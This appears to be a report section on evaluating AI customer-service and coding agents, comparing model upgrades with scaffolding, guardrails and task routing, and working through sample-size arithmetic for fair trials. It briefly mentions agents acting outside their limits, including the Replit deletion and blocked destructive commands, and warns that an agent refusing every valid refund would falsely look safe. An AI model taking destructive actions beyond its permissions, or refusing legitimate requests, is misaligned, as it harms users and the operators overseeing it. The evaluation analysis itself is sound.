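An earlier nine-day trial of candidate agents included two that used the same base model but were trained differently. One learned from examples by a stronger model, and experts found critical errors in 3.1 percent of its reviewed conversations. The rate was 0.9 percent for the other, which learned from a score that rewarded claims supported by the records it had looked up. This reduction came from changing the model itself, not the scaffold around it.

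Still, that training took a lot of design work. Stoianov and colleagues had experts review 674 answers, turned the recurring mistakes into 14 checks, and used ten of them to lower the training score of answers that repeated those mistakes. The company could instead have run similar checks on each answer before sending it. It did not compare the two approaches, so this trial doesn't show which would have prevented more errors.

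### What incidents can show

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents had acted outside their intended limits during misconfigured tests. Incidents like these and the Replit deletion show that such failures are possible, and sometimes which limit was missing. They don't show how often such failures happen, because people rarely publish reports when an agent finishes its work safely or a guardrail stops it.

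Counting incidents before and after a redesign isn't enough to show whether the redesign reduced failures. If an airline's agent caused four serious incidents last year and two this year, it may have become safer, or it may have handled half as many requests. Even with the same number of requests, a change from four to two could easily be chance.

Logs of blocked actions are more informative because they also record actions that could have caused serious damage but were stopped. In the repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied, a guardrail blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the files' shared history. The log doesn't show how many of those commands would have done harm. The guardrail also twice blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command.

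### The case for better models

Someone sceptical of design could accept all of this evidence and argue that better models do most of the work. T-Tech's own offline tests support that view. The company tried its agent on 500 past conversations and counted the text answers that contained an unsupported claim, misrepresented the records or broke a rule about what to tell customers:

| Change to the agent | Faulty answers before | Faulty answers after |
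|---|---|---|
| Replace the open model Qwen3.6-27B with GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 17.5% |
| Have software improve the prompt for Qwen3.6-27B | 68.6% | 58.6% |
| Have GPT-5.5 check its draft before answering | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Give GPT-5.5 the entire knowledge base | 17.5% | 17.1% |

Changing the model cut the rate of faulty answers by 51 percentage points, while the best change to the scaffold cut it by 10. GPT-5.5 also judged the answers and may have scored its own too highly, but that bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

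However, the comparison doesn't capture the full effect of design. Every version already had the tools and a knowledge base that the team had checked against 8,680 factual claims from operators' replies, so Stoianov and colleagues measured only what a little more design added. They did not test GPT-5.5 without the knowledge base, and it could hardly have answered questions about the referral programme's rules from its training alone.

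Evidence from live use points the same way but is weaker. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned conversations with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to different versions of the agent. The study covered about 15,000 users. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 raised user satisfaction by 5.9 percent, and replacing Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 lowered it by 7.8 percent. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3.1 percent.

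These figures are star ratings, not failure rates, and only about 5 percent of interactions received one. The researchers estimated the missing ratings with a statistical model whose predictions matched real ratings only loosely. They corrected for the model's errors, but the difference between the two Sonnet models was not statistically significant using the real ratings alone. The scaffold changes they tested were mild. Besides the plan, they varied how soon the agent summarized old messages, which reduced costs without a detectable loss of satisfaction. No version added a guardrail or an independent check.

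GPT-5 did better than Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users rated it lower after the switch. Test results may therefore not carry over to real use, whether they are for a model or a guardrail.

A newer model can also make an old safeguard unnecessary. For each of five past failures, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored copies of his repository to the state just before he fixed it, then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task with and without the fix. The model finished four of the five tasks. In three of them, the failure did not occur even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent added a new skill file but left the old skill count in other documents. It made this mistake in all three runs without the fix, an automated check, and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

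Three runs per condition are too few to show that a failure will not recur. In one of the three tasks that went well, a written rule against the mistake stayed in place in both conditions, and in another the agent never came close to running the dangerous command. The original failures had also happened with other models and tools. The experiment's method is more useful than its result. It took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so an airline could afford to run a similar test whenever it changes its model.

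Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, help explain which safeguards might become unnecessary. They gave models from seven developers the same instructions and tools for 150 tasks at a simulated computer shop. Weaker models often failed at using tools and planning. One older model looked up loyal customers by entering "gold" as a customer number. When stronger models failed, it was mostly because they didn't infer something that nobody had stated. GPT-5 read a message from a parent who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived, but did not recognize the request as a return.

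A stronger model wouldn't have used "gold" as a customer number, an error that code could also have caught. But code can't easily infer a return from a remark about a package. If models keep improving, the simplest checks may therefore catch fewer errors, and the remaining errors may be harder to describe in a rule. The best model in the study, which Ritchie and colleagues tested in December 2025, still failed about 40 percent of the tasks, though newer models probably do better.

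Better models are less likely to help where the problem lies outside the model, as with an outdated policy page. In the Princeton tests, better models were also not always more consistent. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because new ones broke agents designed around the old models' behaviour.

The most capable general model isn't always the best one for a particular task. In offline tests, Borovkov and colleagues trained a small model on their operators' past work, and it chose the same tool as the operator 79 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, working from a prompt, did so 48 percent of the time. The measure favours the trained model, since an action can be right even if the operator chose a different one. But much of what an agent needs to know about a company's procedures is in that company's records, and a newer general model will not have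 learned it.

### Easier tasks

Failures can also fall because an agent gets easier work. Suppose the airline's agent fails on 2 percent of its 150 routine requests a day and 20 percent of its 50 difficult ones. It fails 13 times a day, a rate of 6.5 percent. If the airline sends all the difficult requests to staff, the agent's failure rate drops to 2 percent, although the agent has not improved.

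That may still be a good decision. If staff get 5 percent of the difficult requests wrong, total failures fall from 13 a day to between five and six. Customers benefit, and choosing which requests the agent handles is a legitimate part of coordination. But the airline should describe the result as a better division of work, because someone who read only that failures had fallen from 6.5 to 2 percent might expect the agent to handle the difficult requests too.

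Many of the deployed agents in the survey work within narrow limits, so any low failure rate among them could reflect easy tasks as well as good checks. In T-Tech's tests, random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of customers, so easier tasks can't explain differences between the whole groups. They could still explain a low error rate among only the cases that an agent chose to finish.

### How large a fair test would have to be

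Suppose the airline's agent now fails on 2 percent of refund requests, and the airline wants to know whether a new set of checks reduces that to 1 percent. It would keep the model the same and randomly assign customers to the old or the new version. A common formula for the number of requests needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 2 and 1 percent, *n* is about 2,300, and the airline would expect about 46 failures in one group and 23 in the other.

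| Failure rate halves from | Requests needed in each group | Days at 200 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | about 200 | 2 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 | 23 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | about 23,500 | 235 |

Collecting 4,600 requests takes just over three weeks, and reviewing them for failures would take nearly 400 hours if each review takes five minutes. Reviewing fewer saves time but can miss a real fall in the failure rate. T-Tech's experts reviewed 722 conversation segments to estimate one agent's rate of critical errors. Comparing two groups of that size would detect a fall in an error rate from 2 to 1 percent only about a third of the time.

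For the rarest failures, the test would take almost eight months, so an airline that replaces its model twice a year would change it before the test ended. The airline could shorten the test by also counting near misses, such as refunds that a later check stopped, because these happen more often. But the test would then measure near misses, so the airline would have to assume that serious failures fall along with them.

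The airline needs four groups to separate the effect of the new checks from that of the new model: the old and new models, each with and without the checks. The same 4,600 requests, divided among the four groups, are enough to estimate the average effect of each change if both effects are about one percentage point. Finding out whether the checks help one model a percentage point more than the other takes roughly four times as many requests.

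The reviewers shouldn't know which version handled a request, and the airline should define what counts as a failure before it sees any results. It should also keep each customer in one group, because somebody who gets a refusal from one version may write again and reach the other. The airline has to count the valid refunds that the agent refused and the cases that the agent passed to staff in both groups. Otherwise, a version that refused every refund would look successful because it made no improper payments.
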